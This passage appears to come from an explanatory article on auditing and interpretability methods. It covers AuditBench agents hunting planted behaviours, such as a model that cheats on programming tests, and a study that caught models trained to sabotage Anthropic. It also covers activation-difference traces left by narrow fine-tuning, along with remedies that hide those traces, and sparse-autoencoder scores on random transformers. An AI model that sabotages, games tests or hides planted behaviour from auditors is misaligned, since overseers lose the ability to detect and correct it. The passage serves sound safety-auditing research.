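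A low success rate can also result from how the agent uses a tool, rather than from the tool itself. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where text completion without generated prompts was available, the agent never used it.

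Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rate does not measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models in a smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sabotage models were not trained to conceal their behaviour, which makes them easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

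### Narrow training leaves traces

A full-size model with a planted behaviour can still be an unusual model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with fine-tuning on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They found the topic without using any text about it:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts.
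2. Subtract the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes.

For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary". Minder and colleagues also asked a model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When they added the difference, the model's reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

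They gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

The likely cause is that every training text shared a topic. A model can then lower its training error by encoding that topic constantly, even when it processes unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of the three models got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the signal was a form of overfitting. The third, from Google's Gemma family, had changed so much in fine-tuning that its result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

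They tried three remedies on models with planted false facts:

- **Adding unrelated text.** One unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic. But the models also believed the false facts less, especially a small Llama model.
- **Using fewer fine-tuning texts.** This weakened both the traces and the belief.
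- **Suppressing the unwanted direction during training.** This helped only a little.

The first remedy may help explain why AuditBench's transcript-trained models were harder to investigate than its document-trained ones. Half of the conversations used to train the transcript models were ordinary ones, though the two kinds of training differ in other ways too. AuditBench's tools did not compare a model with its original version, which is how Minder and colleagues found the traces. An investigator who had the original Llama model could make that comparison and would probably do better.

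These traces make a successful test less impressive, because a tool that finds a planted behaviour may have found only a side effect of narrow training. A failure is more worrying when the model should have been easy to investigate, although some failures in AuditBench could be due to the agent's mistakes.

### What if the transformer has learned nothing?

One useful check that doesn't require a known answer is to compare a method's results on a trained network with its results on a random one. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did it for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Heap and colleagues randomised the model that the autoencoder was trained on, whereas Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the autoencoder itself.

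They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start);
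- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that the input carried no usable information.

To score a latent, one of the autoencoder's learned directions, they had a language model read texts that activate the latent and write a description of it. The model was then given texts with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activate the latent. Researchers often treat a high score on such a test as a sign that an autoencoder has found real features.

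In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The version with meaningless input scored close to chance, so the test gives low scores when there is nothing to describe. The smallest model showed a clearer gap between the trained and randomised versions. The autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well for randomised models as for trained ones.

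A random transformer can get good scores because it still passes on information about its input. Suppose a token's starting vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values that are mostly zero and D holds the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged and still mostly zero. Only the directions are new, and a sparse autoencoder can learn them. Transformers also have nonlinear layers, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random network with such a layer can preserve this structure or strengthen it.

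The descriptions may therefore be correct. If a latent in a random transformer responds only to the token "dog", "the word dog" describes it accurately. But the model did not learn this feature and does nothing useful with it. A high average score for a trained model could come largely from latents like this.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each sparse autoencoder latent, and found a difference between trained and randomised models that the description scores did not show. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. One would expect this if they stood for more abstract features, although a latent that responds to many tokens isn't necessarily abstract. In the randomised models, most latents continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

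The result also depends on the kind of data. On chess, sparse autoencoders recovered far more of the board from a trained transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest language is different because individual words are rare and already correspond to concepts. In chess, a useful concept like a fork (one piece attacking two others) need not be rare, and no single move in the written record stands for it.

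Researchers can test a method on a transformer with random weights that has the same size and design as the model they want to explain, which avoids the differences in scale that limit Tracr and InterpBench. If the method scores as well on the random transformer as on the trained model, the score is not evidence that the method has found something the model learned. A higher score on the trained model is better evidence, but the method's explanations of what the model learned could still be wrong.
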